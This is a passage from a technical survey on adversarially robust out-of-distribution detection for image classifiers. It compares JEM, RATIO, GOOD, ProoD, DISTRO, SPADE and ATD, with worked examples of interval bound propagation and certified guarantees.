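The choice of score matters because JEM's sampling and the test attack work on different quantities. Suppose a three-class JEM outputs 10, 7 and 7 for a cat photograph and 2, −6 and −6 for a house number. The log-density, apart from the constant log Z, is 10.1 for the cat and 2.0 for the house number, so a density-based detector ranks them correctly. But the confidence is 91% for the cat and 99.9% for the house number. Energy training can lower the density of the house number and still leave the classifier overconfident about it.

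JEM's training may explain its strangely low AUROC on uniform noise, which was 11.8 without an attack. Its sampling chains start from uniform noise, so training probably lowers the density of noise-like images but does not directly lower the classifier's confidence on them. On unaltered OOD images overall, JEM's average confidence was 69.7%, higher than the ordinary classifier's 62.0%. Augustin and colleagues wrote that they could not confirm Grathwohl and colleagues' claim that JEM does not confidently classify nonsensical images.

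JEM's density can't do better under attack than on clean data, so its worst-case AUROC is at most 67 on both house numbers and CIFAR-100. Under attack, RATIO scored 81.3 on house numbers and 73.0 on CIFAR-100. JEM's density could match RATIO in the worst case only if the attack overestimated RATIO's worst-case AUROC by at least 14 points on house numbers and 6 on CIFAR-100.

The same reasoning applies to Glow, PixelCNN++ and IGEBM, which did worse on unaltered house numbers than RATIO did on altered ones. Their clean AUROCs on house numbers were between 24 and 63 in Du and colleagues' comparison. The reasoning does not apply to Du and colleagues' own energy-based model, which did better on unaltered house numbers and CIFAR-100 images than RATIO did on altered ones. Whether that model would beat RATIO under attack is unknown.

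### Comparing methods that use no outliers

The robust detectors were trained with outliers from Tiny Images, while JEM was trained without outlier data. This gives the robust detectors a particular advantage on CIFAR-100, whose images also come from Tiny Images. A classifier adversarially trained only on in-distribution images is a fairer comparison for JEM, because neither uses outliers.

Augustin and colleagues tested several such classifiers. The table includes two with an l2 training radius of 0.5, one they trained themselves and one trained earlier by another research group. JEM was also trained by others, so its closest match is the second classifier. All four methods in the table use the highest class probability as their score.

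| OOD images | Ordinary classifier | JEM | ID-only adversarial, borrowed | ID-only adversarial, their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 96.8 → 0.0 | 89.3 → 7.3 | 91.9 → 57.1 | 93.5 → 62.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.6 → 0.0 | 87.6 → 19.2 | 84.3 → 47.9 | 85.3 → 48.5 |
| ImageNet | 91.6 → 0.0 | 86.7 → 21.2 | 84.8 → 50.6 | 85.9 → 51.1 |
| Uniform noise | 95.0 → 9.4 | 11.8 → 2.5 | 46.1 → 20.7 | 83.2 → 62.0 |

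On photographs, the borrowed classifier beats JEM by 29 to 50 points under attack, although the two score within four points of each other on unaltered images. Outlier data therefore cannot explain all of RATIO's lead. On CIFAR-100, RATIO beats JEM by 54 points under attack, and more than half of that lead remains when neither detector in the comparison uses outlier data.

The two adversarially trained classifiers also give an idea of how much training details matter. They share a method and a radius, but Augustin and colleagues altered their training images more aggressively, for example by recolouring them and masking out patches. Over six OOD datasets, their own classifier averaged 57.4 under attack and the borrowed one 48.5. This nine-point difference is large but much smaller than RATIO's lead over JEM on photographs. On uniform noise, the two classifiers differ by 37 points even without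 an attack, so JEM's poor result there could come partly from training details.

JEM also used a different network, a wide residual network without batch normalisation, while RATIO, outlier exposure and the binary discriminator all used a standard 50-layer residual network. Removing batch normalisation from an otherwise ordinary network raised its classification error on CIFAR-10 from 4.2% to 6.4%.

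Augustin and colleagues also tested JEM without its optional refinement step. Grathwohl and colleagues had proposed running a few steps of Langevin sampling from each test image before classifying it, to move an altered image back towards the training data. This helped JEM classify ID images more robustly, even when the attacker could compute gradients through the sampling. But refinement might not help an OOD detector, because it could also make a house number look more like a CIFAR-10 image.

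### Does the matching radius explain the result?

RATIO had an advantage because its training used the same l2 radius of 1.0 around outliers as the test, whereas JEM's training is not tied to any norm or radius. Grathwohl and colleagues had raised a similar concern about robust classification, where each adversarially trained model was tested on the type of attack it was trained against, while a single JEM was tested on both l2 and l∞ attacks.

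The binary discriminator provides some evidence that robustness does not depend on an exact match. Yin, Li and Rohde trained it with half RATIO's outlier radius and at most half as many search steps, but it did about as well as RATIO in the test. It also used no class labels, so labels do not seem essential for robust detection on these datasets.

Augustin and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images within an l∞ radius of 8/255, although they had trained RATIO only on l2 changes. JEM classified 7.2% of the altered images correctly, compared with 29.2% for RATIO-0.25 and 37.7% for RATIO-0.5. These results are for ID images, so RATIO's lead in OOD detection could still be smaller in the l∞ norm than in l2.

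Yin, Li and Rohde also tested discriminators on larger, 256 × 256 pixel photographs under attacks with an l2 radius of 7. The AUROC of their cat detector fell from 99.7 to 99.5 against ImageNet photographs, and that of their church detector fell from 90.8 to 87.1 against CIFAR-10 images. They had no density model to compare these with. To check the attack, they raised the radius to 100, which brought the AUROC below 14 on every dataset. Following the gradients therefore led to high-scoring images at this larger radius, which makes severe gradient masking less likely.

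### What density models can offer

A density model can be trained without class labels or outliers. This would suit a factory that has many photographs of intact parts but few examples of defects, and no natural way to divide the parts into classes. Outlier exposure and RATIO would need both labels and outliers, while binary adversarial training would need outliers but not labels.

Better density models also come close to the robust detectors on unaltered images. Du and colleagues' energy-based model scored 91 on house numbers, compared with 93.0 for the binary discriminator, which was trained on Tiny Images. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 83 and 88.3. An ordinary classifier outscored both on each dataset, with 96.8 and 91.6, but it requires labels.

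The robust methods depend on outliers, which is a weakness. According to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), detectors that assume a particular form for OOD data succeed only if that form is realistic. Methods that avoid outliers can also fail, even with a perfect density model.

Du and colleagues reported one result that bears indirectly on robustness. They ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent on the energy, which leads to images with very high probability under the model. With their model, the resulting images looked like typical training images, while with the older IGEBM, the search on CIFAR-10 produced images with strange colours. Their model may therefore have fewer false regions of very high density. But an attacker only needs to raise a house number's density to the level of an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, and the search did not test whether a change within a radius of 1.0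 can do that.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes a correction for normalizing flows that requires no retraining. It builds on the finding that OOD inputs become easier to detect by likelihood when their entropy increases. A measure of similarity to the training data controls the correction, and the final score is still the flow's likelihood. The method put ID and OOD data in the expected order across ten pairs of datasets. An attacker could also target the similarity measure, because an OOD image altered to seem similar to the training data might receive too little correction.

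### A fair test

A fair comparison between density scores and robust detectors would control several things at once.

- **The score under attack.** Each attack should raise the score that the detector actually uses. For JEM, this means testing the density as well as the class probability.
- **Outlier data.** Both sides should have the same outliers, or neither should have any. A density model can use them too, either as starting points for its sampling chains or to train the background model of a likelihood ratio.
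- **The network and training images.** Architecture, image augmentation and the number of passes through the data should match as far as the methods allow.
- **The norm and radius.** The test should include some that neither side used in training.
- **The strength of the search.** The attacks should have the same number of steps and restarts, with adjustments where a score has no convenient gradient.

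Attacks sometimes need to be adapted to the detector's score. *TriScore* (2026) describes an attack on a detector that combines three scores, one of which divides by a squared gradient norm. Following the exact gradient of that score would require second derivatives, as it would for JEM's gradient-norm score. The attack instead recalculates the norm at each step but treats it as a constant when computing the direction of the next change. The researchers first checked that their differentiable version of the detector gave the same distribution of scores on unaltered images as the real one. The attack starts from ID images and tries to make the classifier mislabel them without the detector flagging them, so its results do not measure worst-case OOD detection.

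No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to attack both true density scores and robust detectors under one protocol. The closest is Yin, Zhang and colleagues' 2025 test of DAT, which attacked DAT's energy score and RATIO's confidence with the same l2 radius of 1.0. RATIO detected altered images of house numbers far better than the energy score did. However, the energy score is not a density, so this result may not carry over to a model trained by maximum likelihood.

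Several groups have combined energy-based models with adversarial training, and their models would be useful additions to such a test. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) lists work by Lee, Yang and Oh that adversarially trains a joint energy-based model for both robust classification and OOD detection. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) cites their work as evidence that adversarial training can improve detection, and reports that the method also stabilizes the training of these models.

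*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) proposes modelling the distributions of original and adversarially altered images together. Its training brings the energies of altered and unaltered ID images closer together. This should make the density more stable around an ID image, such as a photograph of a cat, but it does not directly lower the density around an OOD image, such as a house number. Under attack, the model could therefore have the same weakness as a classifier adversarially trained only on ID images.

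## Can worst-case detection be guaranteed?

Researchers can prove a minimum worst-case AUROC for some detectors, but the proofs cover only small changes to the input, and the guaranteed values depend heavily on the ID data. The best are above 97 when the ID data are house numbers, but close to 50, the level of guessing, when the ID data are CIFAR-10 and the OOD data are CIFAR-100.

A certificate proves that no point within a given radius of an OOD image can score above a stated bound. If that bound is below the detector's threshold, no attack within the radius, including any future attack, can get the image accepted. Each proof covers only one image, so a guaranteed AUROC holds for the images in the test set and is only evidence of how the detector would do on others.

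### A guarantee from density models

The first certificates of low confidence came from density models. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), Hein and Meinke combined a classifier with two density estimates, p_in for ID data and p_out for outliers. Each is a mixture of Gaussians. The combined model, known as CCU (certified certain uncertainty), gives class k the probability

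pₖ(x) = [ p(k | x, ID) · p_in(x) + (1/K) · p_out(x) ] / [ p_in(x) + p_out(x) ]

where p(k | x, ID) is the classifier's own output. Where the ID density is much higher, the model follows the classifier. Where the outlier density is much higher, all K classes get nearly equal probabilities. If r is the ratio p_in/p_out, the confidence can be at most (r + 1/K)/(r + 1), however sure the classifier is. With ten classes, this limit is 55% when the densities are equal and 10.9% when the ID density is a hundredth of the outlier density.

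A one-dimensional example shows why this works far from the data. Suppose both densities are single Gaussians centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for ID data and 2 for outliers. The ratio r is 2 at the centre but 0.005 at a distance of 4, so the limit on the confidence drops from 70% to 10.4%. It keeps falling towards 10% farther out, whereas an ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence keeps rising. The Gaussian formula is also simple enough to bound the ratio over a whole neighbourhood.

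The guarantee therefore comes from a density model, although density models are often poor detectors on their own. The Gaussians can show that an input is far from all of them even if they describe photographs poorly. But they are too crude to separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, so the guarantee is of little use for OOD images that resemble the training data.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tried to convert CCU's guarantees to the l∞ norm. CCU, like the Mahalanobis detector, measures distance relative to how much the training images vary in each direction. Real images hardly vary in some directions, so even a tiny change there counts as a large distance. A neighbourhood wide enough to include every l∞ change of 0.01 was therefore too large to give a useful bound, even around uniform noise. Under attack, CCU's AUROC stayed at 100 on uniform noise but fell from 97.1 to 14.8 on house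 numbers and from 93.0 to 23.3 on CIFAR-100.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can provide guarantees for images closer to the training data. It computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in a network could take, one layer at a time. Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units a and b, and a score s:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

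s = 2a − b

Suppose the inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 give a score of −0.1, and an opponent may change each input by up to 0.1.

1. The first input must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Unit a is highest when x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.3, so it lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. Unit b is lowest when both inputs are at their lowest, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
4. The score is highest when a is high and b is low, so it is at most 2 · 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5.

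The same rule applies in a larger network. A unit's upper limit comes from multiplying each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit, adding these products to the unit's constant, and applying the ReLU. The calculation for the lower limit is the same, but with the upper and lower input limits swapped.

The highest score the opponent can actually reach is 0.3, with inputs of 0.7 and 0.3. IBP gives 0.5 because step 4 combines the highest a, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the lowest b, which requires x₁ = 0.5. This kind of slack accumulates from layer to layer, so IBP's bounds for an ordinary deep network are usually too loose to be useful.

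However, computing the limits takes little more work than running the network normally, and a training program can compute how each weight affects them. The program can therefore train a network to have low upper limits around outliers, which also tends to make the limits tight.

### GOOD: training with certified bounds

Bitterwolf and colleagues used IBP to train a classifier in a method called GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). A classifier's confidence depends on the gaps between its outputs, so they used IBP to compute an upper limit uₖₗ on each gap fₖ − fₗ. For ten classes, this gives 100 limits, including the zero gaps between each class and itself. The confidence anywhere within the radius is then at most

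max over k of 1 / ( exp(−uₖ₁) + … + exp(−uₖ_K) )

For example, if no output can exceed any other by more than 1, the confidence is at most 23.2%. For the chimpanzee photograph that fooled a classifier trained with outlier exposure, one GOOD model guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% at the same radius.

GOOD's training loss has two parts. One is the usual classification loss on unaltered ID images. The other penalises the largest limit m on any gap around each outlier:

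log( m²/2 + 1 )

The logarithm limits the effect of m, which can be very large early in training. A limit of 1,000 would contribute 500,000 without the logarithm but contributes only 13.1 with it. Even with the logarithm, adding the full outlier term at once made the classifier assign equal probabilities to all classes for every image. For CIFAR-10, the researchers started from a trained classifier and gradually increased the radius over about 200 of the 900 passes through the data.

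They also found that certifying every outlier did more harm than good on CIFAR-10, because their outliers from Tiny Images still included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. If training enforces low confidence everywhere around a picture of a truck, the classifier has to become less confident about CIFAR-10's trucks too.

GOOD therefore sorts the outliers in each batch by their certified loss and applies that loss only to a chosen share with the lowest values. For the others, it sets the radius to zero, so the classifier only has to be unsure about the original image. With 128 outliers per batch and a share of 80%, the certified loss covers 102 of them. In a sample batch, the outliers excluded from the certified loss included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes.

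The table shows how this share affects a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 images, with an l∞ radius of 0.01.

| Share of outliers certified | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.5 | 90.3 | 32.4 | 11.8 |
| 60% | 90.2 | 88.6 | 42.6 | 34.9 |
| 80% | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| 90% | 90.2 | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| 100% | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

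Certifying all outliers gives the best guarantee, but the clean AUROC falls well below the 84.3 of an ordinary classifier with the same network. Bitterwolf and colleagues considered certifying 80% of them the best compromise. That gives a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3, which is worse than guessing (50) but far better than the 11.0 that outlier exposure achieved under attack.

The results are much better when the ID images look less like the outliers. With house numbers as ID data and a radius of 0.03, certifying all outliers gave a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1 on CIFAR-10 images and at least 97.3 on the other OOD datasets. The classifier was also slightly more accurate than an ordinary one, at 96.3% compared with 95.5%.

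On handwritten digits, the radius was 0.3, and the guaranteed AUROC varied widely between OOD datasets. It was 99.4 for grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs but 3.3 for handwritten letters. The classifier separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0, although it never saw letters in training. Under attack, the AUROC fell to 53.8, so the true worst case for letters could be anywhere between 3.3 and 53.8.

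GOOD loses little accuracy compared with an ordinary classifier of the same design. Certified robust classification reduces accuracy much more. For example, an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 classifier with guarantees around ID images reached only 71.2% accuracy at a radius of 2/255. GOOD avoids most of this loss because it constrains the classifier only around outliers.

The larger drawback comes from the choice of network. IBP's bounds become loose in deep networks, so GOOD uses a fairly shallow one whose CIFAR-10 accuracy is about 90%, several points below that of a standard residual network. The method also doesn't extend easily to more classes, since the number of gaps grows with the square of K. When Meinke and colleagues ran GOOD's code on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

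### ProoD: certifying only a discriminator

ProoD (2021, published in 2022) avoids these problems by certifying a separate ID/OOD discriminator and leaving the classifier free to use any network. If P(x) is the discriminator's probability that x is ID, the combined model gives class k the probability

pₖ(x) = P(x) · p(k | x, ID) + (1 − P(x)) / K

This is CCU's formula with a trained discriminator in place of the two density models. The classifier's own probability can never exceed 1, so the confidence within the radius is at most

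((K − 1)/K) · (highest P within ε of x) + 1/K

With ten classes and an ID probability of at most 0.2 throughout the neighbourhood, the combined confidence is at most 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. Even if an attacker alters a house number so that the classifier assigns 100% probability to "truck", the combined confidence is still at most 28%.

Meinke and colleagues train the model in three stages.

1. Train the discriminator on unaltered ID images and on outliers, using IBP's upper limit on the discriminator's output around each outlier. It has one output, so it needs one limit instead of 100.
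2. Add a constant Δ to the discriminator's output to raise all its ID probabilities.
3. Freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure, computing the loss from the combined probabilities.

The second stage is necessary because the discriminator learns from equal numbers of ID images and worst-case outliers, which makes its ID probabilities low. With a Δ of 3, the odds that an image is ID rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. An ID probability of 0.05 then becomes 0.51, and the limit on confidence rises from 14.5% to 56%. A larger Δ therefore improves clean detection but weakens the guarantee. Δ was not learned during training, because training would have kept raising it until the guarantee disappeared.

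The discriminator also prevents overconfidence far from the data. The weights in its last layer are all negative, and the layer's ReLU inputs can't be negative. Moving outwards in a fixed direction eventually makes at least one of these inputs grow without limit, unless they all stop changing. Growth in any input lowers the output, so P(x) approaches 0 and the confidence approaches 1/K. The researchers searched for directions that would break this condition, but P(x) fell to zero in all 100 that they found.

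### ProoD's guarantees

The table gives AUROCs for ProoD at an l∞ radius of 0.01, with outliers from OpenImages for the CIFAR models. The third column shows outlier exposure on unaltered images for comparison.

| ID dataset | OOD images | Outlier exposure, clean | ProoD, clean | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.3 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
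| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 92.3 | 91.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 99.9 | 99.9 | 66.2 | 65.7 |

ProoD's accuracy was within 0.2 points of outlier exposure's on all three ID datasets, and its clean AUROC was within 1.3 points in every row. The certificate therefore causes almost no loss of performance on unaltered images. For CIFAR, the small discriminator took about 16 hours to train on one graphics card, while the classifier took just over four.

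ProoD's guaranteed performance nearly matches its measured performance under attack, so the two values closely bound its worst case. The guarantees are not strong, however. On CIFAR-100, an attacker can make ProoD much worse than guessing. Its guaranteed FPR95 was 99.9% or 100% on the main CIFAR test sets, so the guarantee does not rule out an attacker getting nearly every OOD image accepted.

The discriminator alone has a stronger guarantee than the full ProoD model. On CIFAR-100 images, the CIFAR-10 discriminator had a guaranteed AUROC of 57.1, compared with 46.1 for the full model. But its clean AUROC was only 62.9, since a shallow network trained for certification is bad at detecting out-of-distribution images even when they are unaltered. ProoD gets its clean performance from the classifier, which an attacker can fool, and its guarantee from the discriminator.

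ProoD's guarantee for CIFAR-10 holds up fairly well at a larger radius. At 8/255, about three times the training radius, its guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 39.2, and its AUROC under attack was 41.0.

A certified discriminator can also be added to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier. The guarantees were slightly weaker, such as 50.1 instead of 57.5 on flowers. Meinke and colleagues also added the discriminator to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Detection improved in nearly every test, with and without an attack, and the predicted classes stayed the same.

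### How much do attacks miss?

Two attacks on one GOOD model show how much an attack can overestimate a detector's worst-case AUROC. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked their 80% model on CIFAR-100 images and measured an AUROC of 48.2. Meinke and colleagues later attacked the released version of the same model at the same radius and measured 63.9. Both groups calculated a guaranteed AUROC of about 42.

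The later attack therefore overestimated the model's worst-case AUROC by at least about 16 points, even though it combined several kinds of search. Differences between the samples of test images are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The earlier evaluation also included transfer attacks. Meinke and colleagues suggest that GOOD is hard to attack because an attacker trying to raise its confidence must choose a class to push towards essentially at random.

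Attacks can overestimate a detector's robustness, which complicates comparisons between certified and adversarially trained detectors. The released ACET model for CIFAR-10 had an attacked AUROC of 80.5 on CIFAR-100 images, while ProoD trained with the same kind of outliers had a guaranteed AUROC of only 41.9. ACET is probably much more robust, but its true worst case is unknown because the attack that gave 80.5 also overestimated GOOD's robustness. A different ACET model, trained by Bitterwolf and colleagues, offers some reassurance because it scored 74.5 in their own evaluation with transfer attacks.

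Researchers can also try to certify a network after adversarial training. According to Meinke and colleagues, another group did this for ACET models, using more advanced verification methods than IBP, but got significantly weaker guarantees than GOOD's. Adversarial training alone evidently doesn't make a network easy to verify.

### Certification with random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too deep for IBP. It replaces a classifier with one that averages its probabilities over many noisy copies of the image:

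G(x) = average of p(x + noise)

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Two nearby images have mostly overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. Moving the image by an l2 distance of r changes each averaged probability by at most √(2/π) · r/σ, or about 0.8 · r/σ. This limit holds for any classifier.

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used this limit to bound a detector's confidence. If the highest averaged probability at x is p, and p is above 1/2, their theorem states that

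confidence ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p) for every l2 change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. They used σ = 0.12. When p is 0.6, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 0.25, so the confidence can't exceed 80% within a radius of 0.03. When p is above about 0.66, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

The certificate takes far more computation than IBP. Franco and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Averaging over these copies only estimates the true average, so each certificate had a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

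Their guaranteed AUROC for the l2 norm is also not a true lower bound on worst-case performance. The theorem doesn't cover images with p at or below 1/2, and the evaluation gives these a score of 0, as if no attacker could raise their confidence. The radius varies from image to image, and the calculation changes the ID scores too. A safer calculation would use one fixed radius and apply the limit on the averages to every OOD image. For example, with σ = 0.12 and a radius of 0.05, an averaged confidence of 30% could rise to at most 63%.

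### Adding a denoiser

Franco and colleagues also proposed DISTRO, a detector that adds a diffusion model to ProoD. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. DISTRO adds Gaussian noise to each image and removes it in a single step before passing the image to the classifier. This denoising may also remove some of an attacker's changes. The discriminator receives the original image, so ProoD's l∞ certificate still applies.

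The table gives AUROCs averaged over several OOD datasets at an l∞ radius of 0.01. For each ID dataset, the first comparison uses released models. For the second, the researchers retrained both detectors with the same classifier network and 50,000 outliers.

| ID dataset and models | Detector | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, released | ProoD | 98.7 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
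| CIFAR-10, released | DISTRO | 98.7 | 83.2 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | ProoD | 96.9 | 64.6 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | DISTRO | 96.8 | 71.7 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-100, released | ProoD | 90.9 | 43.8 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-100, released | DISTRO | 90.9 | 62.8 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | ProoD | 89.5 | 49.2 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | DISTRO | 88.9 | 51.9 | 29.7 |

The denoiser raised the attacked AUROC in every comparison but never raised the guaranteed AUROC. With the released CIFAR-10 models, the gap between the two grew from about 5 points to 24. The denoiser may make DISTRO more robust, but its random noise may also weaken the attack by making the gradients less reliable, a problem Franco and colleagues acknowledge in their tests on ID images. After retraining, the gains in attacked AUROC shrank to 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100, so they depend heavily on the models.

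Such figures need checking, because one entry in the retrained comparison is inconsistent. It lists an ATOM model with a guaranteed l∞ AUROC of 97.6 but an AUROC of 62.8 under attack at the same radius. A valid guarantee can't be higher than the result of an attack, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Denoising has a clearer benefit for ID images. With certification noise of σ = 0.12, the correct class was certified for 33.9% of CIFAR-10 images with ProoD and 82.8% with DISTRO, while accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same. ProoD was not designed to protect ID images, and its discriminator alone can't do so.

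### Certificates from extreme distances

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) presents SPADE, a statistical detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of training images. SPADE uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, to model how large these distances get within each class. It rejects an image if its distance from the predicted class would be extreme for a genuine member of that class.

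SPADE's guarantee concerns altered training images that the classifier puts in the wrong class. Let D_within be the distance beyond which the detector rejects an image, and D_between a distance that separates the correct class from the wrong one with probability 1 − τ. Let L be the most that the features can move per unit of change in the image. Then, with probability at least 1 − τ, the detector rejects the altered image unless the change is at least

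(D_between − D_within) / L

For example, suppose D_between is 0.9, D_within is 0.4 and L is 10, which gives a minimum change of 0.05. If an attacker changes a photograph of a cat by only 0.03, its features move by at most 0.3. They started at least 0.9 away from the dog images, so they are still at least 0.6 away. If the classifier labels the image "dog", the detector rejects it because 0.6 is more than 0.4.

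This certifies attack detection but not worst-case OOD detection, because the theorem assumes that the attacker starts from a training image. A similar argument could cover OOD images. If the features of a house number lie 0.8 away from those of the nearest truck, the same change of 0.03 leaves them at least 0.5 away. But Atienza and colleagues don't calculate a guaranteed AUROC for altered OOD images, and a large L would make such a guarantee useless.

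The SPADE experiments also provide little evidence of robustness. They altered ID images with a single gradient step of at most 0.004 to fool the classifier, and did not attack the detector. SPADE's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 86.1, while a detector that uses only the distance to nearby training images scored 85.8. On unaltered ImageNet tests, SPADE usually did slightly worse than that simpler detector.

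SPADE's main practical advantage is that it works with an existing classifier and needs no outlier data. Fitting it requires comparing training images with one another, so the computation grows with the square of their number. On CIFAR-100, however, its performance stayed stable with only a small sample of the training images, whereas the simpler detector became much worse.

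## How well do robust detectors hold under stronger attacks and on new outliers?

Certificates cover only small changes, so claims of robustness to larger ones depend on testing with attacks. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) attacked a range of earlier detectors at an l∞ radius of 8/255. When the attack altered both ID and OOD images, none of them had an AUROC above 41.5. The reported results for several newer methods are much better, but some come from attacks that did not target the detector's own score.

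### The 2022 re-examination

Azizmalayeri and colleagues used PGD to lower the detection scores of ID images and raise those of OOD images. They averaged the results over eight OOD datasets, including handwritten digits, birds, flowers, and indoor and outdoor scenes. They trained the defences at the same radius of 8/255 and used food photographs as outlier data for the methods that needed it.

Two of the methods had no adversarial training: a vision transformer and OpenGAN, which trains a discriminator on real and generated outliers. The others were:

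- ordinary adversarial training on ID images;
- HAT (helper-based adversarial training), a version that aims to lose less accuracy;
- OSAD (open-set adversarial defence), which adds denoising layers and trains the network to reconstruct the original image from an altered one;
- adversarial training on ID images with clean outliers;
- ALOE, which perturbs both.

The researchers tested each classifier with four scores: the highest softmax probability, the Mahalanobis score, its relative version, and OpenMax, which recalibrates a classifier's outputs for detection. The table gives AUROCs for whichever score did best when both kinds of image were altered. The last row is ATD, their own method.

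| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | OOD altered | ID altered | Both altered | CIFAR-100, both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN | 97.1 | 42.5 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 8.8 |
| Vision transformer | 95.1 | 44.6 | 42.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| ID-only adversarial | 77.1 | 52.7 | 42.9 | 23.2 | 13.6 |
| HAT | 82.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 | 41.5 | 36.3 |
| OSAD | 82.7 | 55.4 | 54.4 | 25.1 | 21.6 |
| Perturbed ID, clean outliers | 79.7 | 58.6 | 52.8 | 29.8 | 25.5 |
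| ALOE | 84.3 | 53.8 | 66.4 | 28.7 | 26.4 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 69.3 | 55.3 |

Every earlier method did worse than chance when the attack altered both in-distribution and OOD images, which is a harder test because the attacker can change both images in each pair. When the attack altered only OOD images, 12 of the 20 combinations of an adversarially trained classifier and a score stayed above chance (50) on CIFAR-10, but only 3 did on CIFAR-100.

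The attack on ATD took 100 steps, while the attack on the earlier methods took only 10 from one random start. ATD's lead therefore does not come from an easier test, and a longer attack could lower the earlier methods' figures further.

The comparison did not include RATIO or ACET. ALOE's objective has the same form as RATIO's, but here ALOE was trained on photographs of food, a much narrower set than the Tiny Images used for RATIO. ALOE's low score is therefore weak evidence about RATIO.

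OSAD's measured robustness depends heavily on what the attack targets. Its developers had attacked the classifier's predictions instead of the detection score. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues did the same on CIFAR-10 images, OSAD's AUROC was 81.3, but it was only 54.4 when they attacked the detection score. Classification accuracy showed the opposite pattern, at 77.7% when they attacked the detection score and 41.9% when they attacked the classifier.

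### ATD: generating features instead of images

ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) extends binary adversarial training with a generator that supplies extra outliers. The generator produces feature vectors like those inside a classifier, which have far fewer dimensions than images and are easier to imitate.

1. Train a classifier with HAT and remove its last layer. What remains is a function f that turns an image into fairly stable features.
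2. Perturb ID images to lower the discriminator's output D, and real outliers to raise it.
3. Have the generator turn random noise into feature vectors g that the discriminator might mistake for ID features.
4. Train the discriminator to accept the features of the perturbed ID images and reject the other two kinds, and train the generator to fool it.

The discriminator maximises

average over ID images of [ min of log D(f(z)) over z within ε of x ] + α · average over outliers of [ min of log(1 − D(f(z))) over z within ε of x′ ] + (1 − α) · average over generated features of [ log(1 − D(g)) ]

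The weight α was 0.5, so real and generated outliers counted equally. Generated features need no PGD search because the generator is already trained to raise D. In a version that generated images, the researchers also perturbed the generated outliers, and the AUROC with both inliers and outliers attacked fell slightly, from 56.0 to 54.6.

The robust features matter most. Replacing them with features from an ordinary classifier lowered the AUROC from 69.3 to 2.9 when both inliers and outliers were perturbed. With HAT features but a discriminator trained without perturbations, it was 51.1, higher than any earlier method. The main ablation has no version without a generator, so it doesn't show how much the generated outliers contribute.

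Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked ATD with images made to fool seven other detectors. ATD's AUROC never fell below 86.5, compared with 69.3 under direct attack. When a detector masks its gradients, transferred images often do more damage than a direct attack, the opposite of this result. But each transferred image came from a single gradient step, so this was a mild test.

Another of their results suggests that even 100 steps of PGD can greatly overstate robustness. On CIFAR-100, ATOM scored 72.8 with only OOD images altered, almost the same as ATD's 73.9. Yet Meinke and colleagues' combined attack had left a CIFAR-100 ATOM model with almost no robustness at less than a third of the radius. Different models and OOD datasets may explain part of this gap, but ATD did not face the combined attack in these tests, so its worst-case score could also be much lower.

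### Four later methods

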